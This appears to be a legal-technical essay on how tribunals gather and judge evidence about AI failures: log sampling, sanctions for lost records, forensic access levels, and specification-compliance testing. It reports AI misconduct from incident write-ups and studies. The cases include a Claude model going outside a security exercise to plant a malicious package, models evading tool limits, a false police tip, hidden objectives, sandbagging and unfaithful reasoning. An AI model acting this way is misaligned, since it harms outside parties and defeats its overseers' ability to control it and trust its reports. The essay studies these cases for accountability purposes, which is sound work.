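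A statistician in this position would normally list all the logs from the relevant period, check for gaps, and then divide the list into groups, such as months or model versions, so that the sample doesn't miss an important group by chance. A computer then picks logs at random from each group. If the statistician records the list and the random numbers, either side can repeat the selection and confirm that nobody swapped a log afterwards. Like the administrator of an inspection room, the statistician doesn't need a theory of why a model misbehaves, so suitable people should be fairly easy to find.

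A fairly small random sample can measure how often something happens. Suppose a purchasing agent gets the quantity wrong in 1 per cent of its orders. A random sample of 10,000 orders would usually give an estimate between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, whether the agent placed a million orders or a billion. A sample of that size would be enough to show whether errors became more common after a change to the system prompt.

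A random sample of 20 million conversations would probably not include the order that caused the loss. If the company has 20 billion conversations, the sample has a one in a thousand chance of including any particular one. It could also miss a very rare fault. If a fault occurred in 1,000 of the 20 billion conversations, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains none of them. An expert who finds no example in the sample has shown that the fault is rare, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that the fault did not harm the claimant. Robert Worden made a similar mistake about Horizon's bugs.

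The sample also has to come from the right logs. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so most sessions in a random sample would have been irrelevant. An expert who suspected such a bug should ask for a sample of idle sessions.

No method of selection can make up for logs that are missing for a reason connected with the dispute. Suppose 5 per cent of conversations are gone, and 1 per cent of the rest contain a fault. If the missing conversations contained the fault at the same rate, the true rate is still about 1 per cent. If users tended to delete conversations that had gone wrong, and 20 per cent of the missing ones contained the fault, the true rate is nearly 2 per cent. A larger sample of the surviving logs would not correct the error, because it would only measure the 1 per cent rate more precisely.

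### When the records are gone

If a lost log cannot be recovered, a tribunal can still change which party the loss harms. American federal judges can do this through several remedies under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

| Remedy | Effect | When a judge can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The party at fault pays the expenses it caused | After most failures to disclose, unless the party had a good justification |
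| Exclusion | The party cannot rely on certain evidence | If it broke an order, or if losing electronic records harmed its opponent |
| Established facts | The court treats a disputed fact as proved | If the party broke a disclosure order |
| Adverse inference | The judge or jury presumes that lost electronic records would have hurt the party that lost them | If the party meant to deprive its opponent of them |
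| Judgment | The party loses the case without a full trial | If it broke an order or destroyed electronic records deliberately, usually in the worst cases |

Intent makes a large difference. In the Tesla case, Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent and ordered costs. The publishers say OpenAI intended to deprive them of the logs, but for deletions after May 2025 they can also rely on the breach of an order, without having to prove intent. An early preservation order therefore helps a claimant even if the other side ignores it.

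The publishers have asked for all of these remedies except judgment. They want the court to accept as established that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" copying, and to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations. The bar is easier to justify, because a party that has altered a sample should not benefit from it, and the publishers would still have to prove their case from other evidence. Accepting the copying as established would settle much of the dispute about ChatGPT's output without anyone having seen the missing logs, which is the basis of OpenAI's complaint about an end run.

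Arbitrators who follow the IBA rules can draw an adverse inference if a party has no satisfactory explanation for a missing document, even without proof of intent. Routine deletion before anyone complained might well be a satisfactory explanation. Arbitrators can also take bad faith into account when they divide the costs.

Arbitrators have less power than courts to preserve evidence. They cannot punish a party for contempt of court, and their orders usually do not bind outsiders, so the parties may have to ask a court for help. English courts can order the preservation of evidence for an arbitration, and since August 2025 the Arbitration Act has expressly stated that these orders can bind outsiders. A customer in arbitration with an operator could seek such an order to stop the model's developer from deleting its logs. But a party has little chance of appealing if arbitrators draw an unfair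 inference against it.

A tribunal should draw inferences only about what the missing record contained. Suppose the operator of the purchasing agent overwrites its system prompt after a customer complains about 1,000 unwanted printers. A tribunal could reasonably infer that the old prompt contained an error about quantities. It would still need some evidence that such an error could have produced this order, perhaps from tests on the same model using prompts with similar errors.

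Rule 37's provision on lost electronic records also applies only to records that once existed. For years, Fujitsu kept no log of the changes its privileged users made to Horizon, so it had no such log to lose. A company that records almost nothing may therefore be safer from sanctions than one that records everything and deletes some of it, unless another law requires it to keep logs.

### Legal duties to keep logs

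The European Union's AI Act creates such a duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system and notice substantial changes to it. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each is responsible only for the logs under its own control. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period.

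These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed amendments that year that postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the logs may not contain what a tribunal needs. Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, a provider might record each recommendation and its time but omit the version of the system prompt. Six months is also short, because a rejected job applicant may not suspect the software until much later, and an English claimant normally has six years to sue for breach of contract. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would not usually count as high-risk.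 The Act's logging articles do not give an injured person a right to see the logs, although separate EU rules make it easier to obtain evidence and prove a claim.

American state laws on frontier AI concentrate on reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. The California report needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The state does not have to release the report under its public records law.

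Under SB 53, a developer that redacts part of a safety document it has to publish must keep the full text for five years. That could help a claimant establish what the developer had promised about its model. But neither state's law sets a minimum period for keeping ordinary logs of prompts and answers. Most failures also will not qualify as critical safety incidents, which in California mainly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The PocketOS deletion would almost certainly not have qualified.

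For most business customers, the contract is therefore the best place to create a duty to keep records. It could require the supplier to keep each session's inputs, outputs, tool calls, times, model version and prompt version for as long as the customer can sue, and to suspend deletion as soon as the customer reports a failure. The customer could also arrange to receive a daily copy of the logs, so it would not depend on the supplier to find them.

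## What investigators can learn from logs, weights and training data

A customer with complete logs can show what an AI agent did, but may be unable to show why. If a mistake in the system prompt caused the behaviour, the operator has the evidence. If the model learned the behaviour in training, the evidence is in the developer's weights and training data, which the customer has probably never had a right to see.

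*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. With black-box access, an investigator sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds the logs, system prompt, retrieved documents, settings, and records of the tools the system used. White-box access adds the weights and the training data. Investigators often have a mixture, such as logs without the system prompt, or weights without the training data.

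### One failure, three investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the three levels with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant that runs on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have planted bad examples in the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. A false document may have got into the store that the assistant searches, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in text it read (prompt injection). A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be the cause.

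The firm has grey-box access. It compares the logs with the prompts, documents and transaction records, and finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. It cannot examine the model, so it reaches a conclusion with medium confidence.

The model's developer has white-box access and links the bad advice, with high confidence, to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. A regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the firm passes on. It tests a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, and shows that the harmful advice was systematic. But its confidence is low because it can't tell whether the cause was in the model or in the inputs, and it then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

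Nobody has measured these confidence levels. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their procedure "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has yet evaluated it on real investigations.

In a lawsuit, the developer that made the high-confidence finding would also be a likely defendant. A tribunal could accept the finding fairly easily here, because poisoned training data counts against the developer. If the developer had used the same private evidence to clear its model and blame the firm's documents, the firm would want its own expert to repeat the analysis. The firm's finding also needs care, because its checks ran as configured and still let an unauthorised transaction through, so the configuration may be a second cause.

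### What disappears first

Digital investigators traditionally collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems.

| Evidence, starting with the shortest-lived | Chance of recovering it |
|---|---|
| Working memory of the AI chips | Very low unless somebody set up recording beforehand |
| The full text given to the model, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | Usually lost with the request unless the system saved it |
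| Messages in transit between the agent and its tools | Only if somebody was capturing the traffic |
| Memory of the computer that runs the agent | Possible in principle, but the tools for reading it are immature |
| Logs | Usually good if logging was switched on |
| The store of documents that the system searches | Good, but the contents keep changing |
| Saved records of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory | Good if the software keeps them |
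| Weights | Good for the developer, but few others have them |
| Training data and records of the training | The most stable, but usually only the developer has them |

The evidence that best explains a failure is often out of the injured party's reach, because short-lived evidence survives only if somebody arranged to record it, and long-lived evidence stays with the developer.

The best evidence depends on whether the cause lies in training or in the model's input. If a purchasing agent ordered 1,000 printers because of a new line in its system prompt, the best evidence is the text the model received, which the operator may have saved. A tribunal should first protect the evidence likely to be lost soonest. An order to preserve the logs and the document store is urgent, whereas the developer will probably still have the weights some months later.

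### What an agent leaves behind

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can send emails, run commands and edit files on its owner's computer. They installed it on a test machine, gave it a series of tasks, copied the disk after each one and compared the copies to see which files had changed.

The session transcripts were the most informative source. They record the user's messages, the commands the agent issued, the results, the times and any change of model. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript. Old copies of the settings file show roughly which model and permissions the agent had on a given date.

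OpenClaw also keeps a running log, but it deletes log files older than 24 hours. An investigator who obtains the log before it is deleted can compare it with the transcript. A command that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has tampered with the transcript.

The full text the model received is missing. An investigator has to reconstruct it from the transcript, settings and memory files, and may overlook a change the owner made to one of those files by hand.

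A transcript can also mislead an expert about who gave an instruction. An OpenClaw agent can delegate part of a job to a second agent, whose transcript may label the request as coming from the user. An expert who read only that transcript might wrongly tell the tribunal that the user gave the instruction. The expert could correct the mistake by checking the first agent's records.

Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, and other agents may keep far fewer records. They compared their findings with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents, in which researchers recovered no structured record of the agents' actions.

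Even a full set of logs is weaker evidence because the system under suspicion produced it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate recorders that the agents cannot control, which would record each time an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message, writes to memory or delegates a task. Every entry would be numbered, so a deletion would leave a visible gap, although the gap would not show what the missing entry contained. This is only a proposed design, and it would miss anything the agents did through an unmonitored channel.

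### Replay and version attestation

An investigator with good records can replay a request but may not get the same result. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically each time, even after holding constant everything they could control. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check regularly.

They give three reasons. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random, so a small early difference can lead to a different action later. The text surrounding the request also changes as the agent adds to its memory. Outside services, such as search engines, may return different results the next day.

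A careful replay removes as much of this variation as possible. Sardianos and colleagues propose recording the random seed (the number from which the software generates its random choices), the sampling settings, the model version and every response from a tool. The investigator then feeds the recorded responses back to the agent, so the replay doesn't place another real order for 1,000 printers. If an exact replay is impossible, the investigator has to run the system many times and report the range of results.

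The expert also needs the version of the model that misbehaved, but a developer can update or withdraw a model without telling its customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify the missing tool as version attestation, which they define as a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and other conditions that produced it.

A signed record attached to each answer could provide this. The record would contain a hash of the weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, and similar fingerprints of the system prompt and settings. The fingerprint of the model the expert inspects should match the one in the record. In the printer dispute, this would quickly settle whether the agent was using the old prompt or the new one.

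The EU AI Act requires some logging but does not define version attestation. A signed record of which version ran would not explain why it misbehaved, and an expert could not replay anything unless the developer had kept that version working. A customer who negotiates for attestation should therefore also ask the developer to keep old versions available.

### The model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this is not always reliable evidence of why they did something. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and studied the cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

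That model is now old, but in a September 2026 inquiry Anthropic found a related problem in a much more capable one. Several Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

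In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the model had written about its beliefs.

The investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but it mostly described the same evidence as simulated once it was pursuing the task.

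Asking a model afterwards is not much more reliable. The investigators paused the transcript at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of its answers, but in 27 per cent when they told it the answer was a private note that the operators would not read. An expert who asks a model one question and quotes the reply, as the press did with the "confession" in the PocketOS case, shows only how the model answers that question.

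A claimant may not have a model's full reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert point out that developers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini release summaries of it, so OpenClaw's transcripts contain only those. A tribunal that wants the original text has to order the developer to produce it.

The reasoning is still useful because it can suggest what to test and show which information the model had processed. Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's defences against bots smelled like the real internet, then decided in its next step that it was probably in a simulation. Given that record, a developer could hardly argue that the exercise contained no signs of a real target.

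### Changing one thing and running it again

In an edited replay, the investigator changes one part of the record and reruns the model from that point. This method comes closest to the lawyer's "but for" test and does not require the weights. Anthropic used it at the point when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package. With stronger signs that the system was real, the model stated that the system was real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. But it went beyond the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs with or without those signs. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not seem to have been the main cause.

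The investigators then added a line saying that the target was live on the public internet. The model no longer uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The original prompts had not specified which systems the model could attack. In another edited replay, the investigators inserted a reminder of the permitted targets. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

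Both sides of a claim could use these results. The injured company could argue that a proper instruction would have prevented the break-in. The exercise's designers could reply that the model took nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the start would have stopped influencing it long before the harm. A fair test would repeat the whole exercise many times with the instruction at the beginning, instead of restarting it partway through.

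Edited replays have other weaknesses. In Anthropic's longer replays, another model simulated the tools' responses. The transcript also still contained the earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. AI graders classified most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between two versions of a test than in any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict with both.

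### Looking inside the model

If a fault appeared after an update, an expert can run the same inputs through the old and new versions. With white-box access, the expert can also compare the two sets of weights. That comparison shows which weights changed, but rarely how the changes affect the system's behaviour.

Several methods estimate which training examples contributed most to an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators rather than proof, because in large models they are often approximate and hard for another expert to reproduce. Retraining the model without the suspect examples to see whether the behaviour goes away would be more convincing. A developer could often afford to do that for a small fine-tuning set, like the one in the financial adviser case, but hardly for the whole training of a frontier model.

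Researchers can also study activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes text. In the Mythos 5 inquiry, Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into a written description and another that scores how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word. The descriptions can contain made-up details, and the scores cover only single words. The investigators gave more weight to concepts that both tools found. They still concluded only that the results "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

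Anthropic's investigators most trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since both depend on the model giving an honest and accurate account. Their preference also suggests that a tribunal should be wary of an expert who presents a reading of activations as a direct view of what a model was thinking.

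Full access does not guarantee an answer. Anthropic searched its training data and its earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem. A claimant might find that result nearly as useful as a root cause, since it shows that a precaution was available, though the developer could reply that it learned this only afterwards.

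### Audits of models with a planted flaw

In a real investigation, nobody can check the findings against a known answer. Researchers have avoided this problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high ratings from a reward model, the automatic scorer that rates a language model's answers during training. They trained the model on invented documents about what the scorer supposedly rated highly, then trained it to act on some of those claims. The documents said, for example, that the scorer gave higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. It also picked up habits that the documents described but the researchers had never rewarded. The researchers trained it not to reveal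 its objective.

Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret more easily. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find the objective.

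The experiment supports the case for white-box access, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have differed in other ways. The result also can't show whether access to the weights or to the training data mattered more. The researchers had planted the objective through documents that a search could find, whereas a flaw that arose from thousands of slightly bad ratings would leave no evidence as obvious as those documents.

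Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reached a different result in *AuditBench* (2026). They built 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of planted behaviour, and had an AI investigator examine them with different sets of tools. The investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools for reading the model's internals sometimes helped. Some tools that worked well on their own were little use to the investigator, perhaps partly because of how it used them.

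The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the investigators had different tasks. In the *AuditBench* experiment, the investigator had to identify a behaviour, and asking many varied questions is a good way to do that. Marks and colleagues' teams had to find the objective behind a collection of odd habits. Claimants usually know the behaviour already, because it harmed them, and need to find its origin. They may therefore gain less from black-box testing than *AuditBench* suggests, especially if the dispute is between a developer and a company that fine-tuned its model.

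A model might also behave differently under inspection. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers trained some models to underperform on certain tests, and a second group could not reliably identify them with any method. Black-box testing failed against models that convincingly imitated weaker ones, and reading the activations was more promising but not dependable. Briefly training an underperforming model on a correct example restored its full ability, but the same training also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. An expert who reports that a model cannot do something should explain how hard they tried to make it do so.

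### A developer investigates itself

Developers have the best access, and they sometimes publish what they find. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

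Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on random webpages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip, claiming to recall somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic could reconstruct the task, the page, the model's instructions and the exact words it submitted. According to the report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". These records are good evidence of what happened, and they suggest a cause. A tribunal would still want to see whether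 the model stopped submitting forms when the instructions did ban it.

Outsiders cannot check most of the other cases because Anthropic did not name the organisations and left out details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are sensible, but the omissions leave Anthropic as the main source on its own conduct.

*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip. The delay did little harm because the police system had marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. If the filter had missed it, detectives could have spent those two months looking for a person who did not exist. The other party's logs may also expire during a delay that long.

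Because Anthropic hurried to publish its findings on the break-ins, its automated search of about 141,000 transcripts in July missed some runs that had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Only the developer could have run that search, so a tribunal should treat a developer's first report as provisional.

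Anthropic has let outsiders check some of this work. It agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts, and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The UK's AI Security Institute had separately found Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside an independent report on the same events.

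A tribunal could use a similar arrangement, starting from the developer's reconstruction and letting an independent investigator search the transcripts and question the staff. Anthropic volunteered, but a developer facing a large damages claim might refuse unless ordered to cooperate. The order should cover only the evidence the tribunal needs for its finding, since many findings do not require the weights.

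| Finding | Minimum access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system gave a particular answer | Black-box: a saved copy of the conversation | The other side may dispute that the copy is genuine |
| The agent sent a particular command at a particular time | Grey-box: logs and tool records | The system made its own records |
| The fault recurs, and how often | Black-box: the ability to run the same version many times | Without version attestation, the expert may be testing a different model |
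| A prompt, document or setting caused the fault | Grey-box: the recorded inputs and the ability to change them and rerun the model | The system may not have saved the full text the model received |
| A model update caused the fault | Black-box: both versions, with everything else unchanged | The developer may have withdrawn the old version |
| Particular training data caused the fault | White-box: weights and training data | Tracing is approximate, and retraining may cost too much |
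| The model's internal state contradicted its stated reasons | White-box: weights and the recorded inputs | Current tools give only weak evidence |

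## Testing whether a model departed from its specification

Once an expert can run the version of a model that misbehaved, they can count how often it does the same thing again, but the tribunal still has to decide whether that was a mistake. This is often easy with ordinary software. Horizon sometimes counted the same pouch of cash twice, which is wrong on any reading of its specification, and one example was enough to prove the error.

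A language model is harder to judge. Its developer writes much of the specification in everyday language, and the principles in it can conflict. The model's answers vary from run to run, so a single bad answer may be a lapse that the supplier never promised to eliminate. The best-known specifications also describe what the developer is aiming for, and the delivered model may fall short of that.

A tribunal can first decide which document binds the defendant, then what the relevant clause means, and finally whether the model's behaviour breached it. The first two decisions belong to the tribunal, although experts can explain technical terms. The third requires experts to design the tests and count the results.

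### Which document binds

A tribunal would start with the contract, which may contain a warranty about the system's performance or refer to an acceptance test, a set of cases that the customer runs before agreeing to pay. A pass shows that the delivered version met the standard on those cases. Unless the contract makes the result conclusive, a pass is weak evidence about a version the supplier installed six months later.

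The operator's system prompt is an instruction to the model, and a customer who never saw it can rarely claim that it was a promise. The prompt matters more in a dispute between the operator and its supplier. If the prompt gives shoppers 60 days to return goods when the real policy is 30, a model that grants a refund on day 45 has followed the operator's instructions.

Developers' published specifications are harder to classify. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, but neither reads like a warranty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as partly a target that current models do not fully meet, with text that is usually up to three months ahead of them. The Model Spec also covers only the model, not other parts of a product such as memory and monitoring. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell,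 Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes Anthropic's "intentions" for Claude.

A published specification can still help a claimant, for example if a contract incorporates it. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a court can consider a producer's public statements about specific characteristics of digital content when judging its quality, though it is debatable whether an online chatbot is digital content. The specification may also be evidence of what a careful developer would have done. OpenAI says it treats accidentally training a model to act against the Model Spec as a serious bug. A claimant could quote that statement if OpenAI knew about such a bug and left it in place without a warning.

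A developer would reply, with some justification, that it should not be worse off than a competitor that published no specification. Liability would add to the pressure on developers to demonstrate adherence. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan warns that this pressure could lead them to write vaguer specifications or leave out behaviours they expect to find difficult.

The tribunal also needs the edition of the specification that was in force when the system acted. OpenAI replaced the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 with a version organised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules and said its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out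 that users can now override the principle on controlling side effects, which they could not do when it had the highest level of authority. If an agent wiped a shared folder in September 2026 after its user had told it not to worry about side effects, the old edition would help the claimant more than the new one.

The public text may also be incomplete. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated that it might not include every detail, so a claimant could ask for disclosure of the internal guidance.

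### What the clause means

An English court asks what a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would have understood a contract to mean. An engineer can explain how the industry uses a word such as "session", but should not tell the tribunal what the parties promised.

Some instructions leave little room for interpretation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which a developer tells a model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. A model that writes three has broken the developer's instruction. But the Model Spec has also included a statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which OpenAI acknowledges people could interpret in many different ways.

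Other rules bind the company, not the model. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including laws, financial regulations and the two developers' specifications, and asked three AI models whether an AI assistant could obey or break each one in a single response or action. At least two of the models said yes for 68 per cent of the obligations in the developers' specifications, but only 25 per cent of those in financial conduct rules. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. If a chatbot once denies being an AI, that is evidence about the design, but the tribunal must still judge what the provider did.

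### How well models follow published specifications

Guo and Wolfe, who work at OpenAI, tested its models with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short marking guide. The researchers took the median score and counted 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

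Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. A score of 87 per cent therefore does not mean that 13 per cent of ordinary conversations break the rules. The score also depends on the cut-off. A lawyer would want to know why an answer graded 5 counted as a breach when one graded 6 did not.

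*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether several developers' models followed those developers' published guidelines, using a model from the same developer as the grader. Compliance differed between developers by nearly 20 per cent. Averaging the scores of three graders from different companies gave similar results, which suggests that favouritism by the developers' own graders did not explain the findings.

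Rhodes and Singer ran tougher tests, with four prompts for each rule: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's firm rules in 58 of 160 tests, or 36 per cent. It broke 71 per cent of those rules at least once. Both figures come from the same answers, so a contract that promises a maximum "failure rate" should define what the rate counts.

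The comparison disadvantages GPT-4o, because OpenAI released the tested version 16 months before that edition of the Model Spec. GPT-5.5, released after that edition, still broke the firm rules in 32 per cent of a smaller set of tests, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-4o. Two Claude models broke the firm rules in Anthropic's constitution much less often, in none of 88 tests for one and three of 87 for the other. But every model, including those from unrelated companies, scored higher on the constitution than on the Model Spec, so the constitution was probably an easier test. The method also tended to drop qualifications from the rules, which would make some acceptable answers look like breaches.

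### How often graders disagree

These studies depend on AI graders, which can grade the same answer differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three AI models judge whether 5,000 answers complied with the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48 per cent of the answers as non-compliant, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each marked about 36 per cent. Any two graders agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.42.

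The researchers checked examples and found that most disagreements came from different readings of the principles, not from carelessness. In one case, Claude judged that an answer had sacrificed accuracy by deliberately leaving out two well-established theories, while o3 found nothing false in it. The questions were unusually difficult. Anthropic's example is whether an internet company should charge low-income communities less, which forces a model to choose between fairness and profit. Graders should agree more often on easier questions, such as one about a refund.

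How often AI graders agree depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *BanglaShield* (2026), two AI graders assessed more than 24,000 answers to prompts in Bangla. They agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether the model had behaved correctly, but only 48 per cent on whether it had "complied" with the prompt, largely because they classified partial answers differently. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two graders agreed on 95 per cent of 140 answers about whether a model had complied with a harmful request. The sample is small, but the result suggests that AI graders can be consistent when the question is well defined.

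People do not always agree with the models either. OpenAI asked members of the public to rank possible answers, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. The people ranked by their own preferences, though, so some of the disagreement may be with the rules rather than with how the model read them.

The choice of grader can decide whether a system has met a numerical target. When Rhodes and Singer had three AI models grade a set of stored answers, GPT-4o's breach rate on the firm rules ranged from 22.5 to 42.5 per cent depending on the grader, though the ranking of the models being graded hardly changed. An expert who uses the same grader for two versions of a system can therefore say which one breaks the rules more often with more confidence than they can give an exact rate, such as 3 per cent. However, testing compliance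 with a warranty that sets a numerical limit requires the rate itself.

If careful graders disagree because they read a clause differently, the tribunal should decide what the clause means and have the answers graded again on that reading, rather than accept the graders' majority vote.

### A refund agent and a 1 per cent limit

Suppose an online retailer buys an AI agent to handle refunds. The supplier warrants that the agent will break the retailer's refund policy in at most 1 per cent of cases. In March the supplier updates the agent, and in April the agent refunds £40,000 for laptops that were never returned. The retailer's expert takes 400 different refund requests from the logs and runs each once through both versions. The updated agent breaks the policy 12 times and the old one twice.

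If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, 400 runs would produce four breaches on average. Chance could produce more, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of breaches.

| Breaches in 400 runs | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 4 | 57 per cent |
| 7 | 11 per cent |
| 9 | 2 per cent |
| 12 | 0.1 per cent |

Twelve or more breaches would occur in only about one such test in a thousand, so the retailer has good evidence that the updated agent exceeds the limit. The best estimate of its breach rate is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.6 to 5.2 per cent.

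The supplier's lawyers should object if anyone says there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their client kept its promise, because the calculation assumes that the rate is 1 per cent and measures how surprising the result would then be. It also assumes that the expert ran only one test. If the expert ran 50 tests and reported only the worst, the result would be much less surprising.

The tribunal's interpretation of the policy can change the statistics. Suppose that in five of the 12 cases the agent only waived a £3 postage charge, and the policy lets "staff" waive small charges. If the tribunal decides that "staff" includes the agent, seven breaches remain. An agent with a breach rate of exactly 1 per cent would commit seven or more breaches in about one test in nine, so the retailer's evidence is far weaker. The retailer might still win, because it has to prove its case only on the balance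 of probabilities.

Grading errors matter more when breaches are rare. An AI grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct answers would report about four breaches in 400 runs of a perfect agent, which is as many as the warranty allows. People should therefore read every answer the grader flags, along with a random sample of the others to look for breaches it missed.

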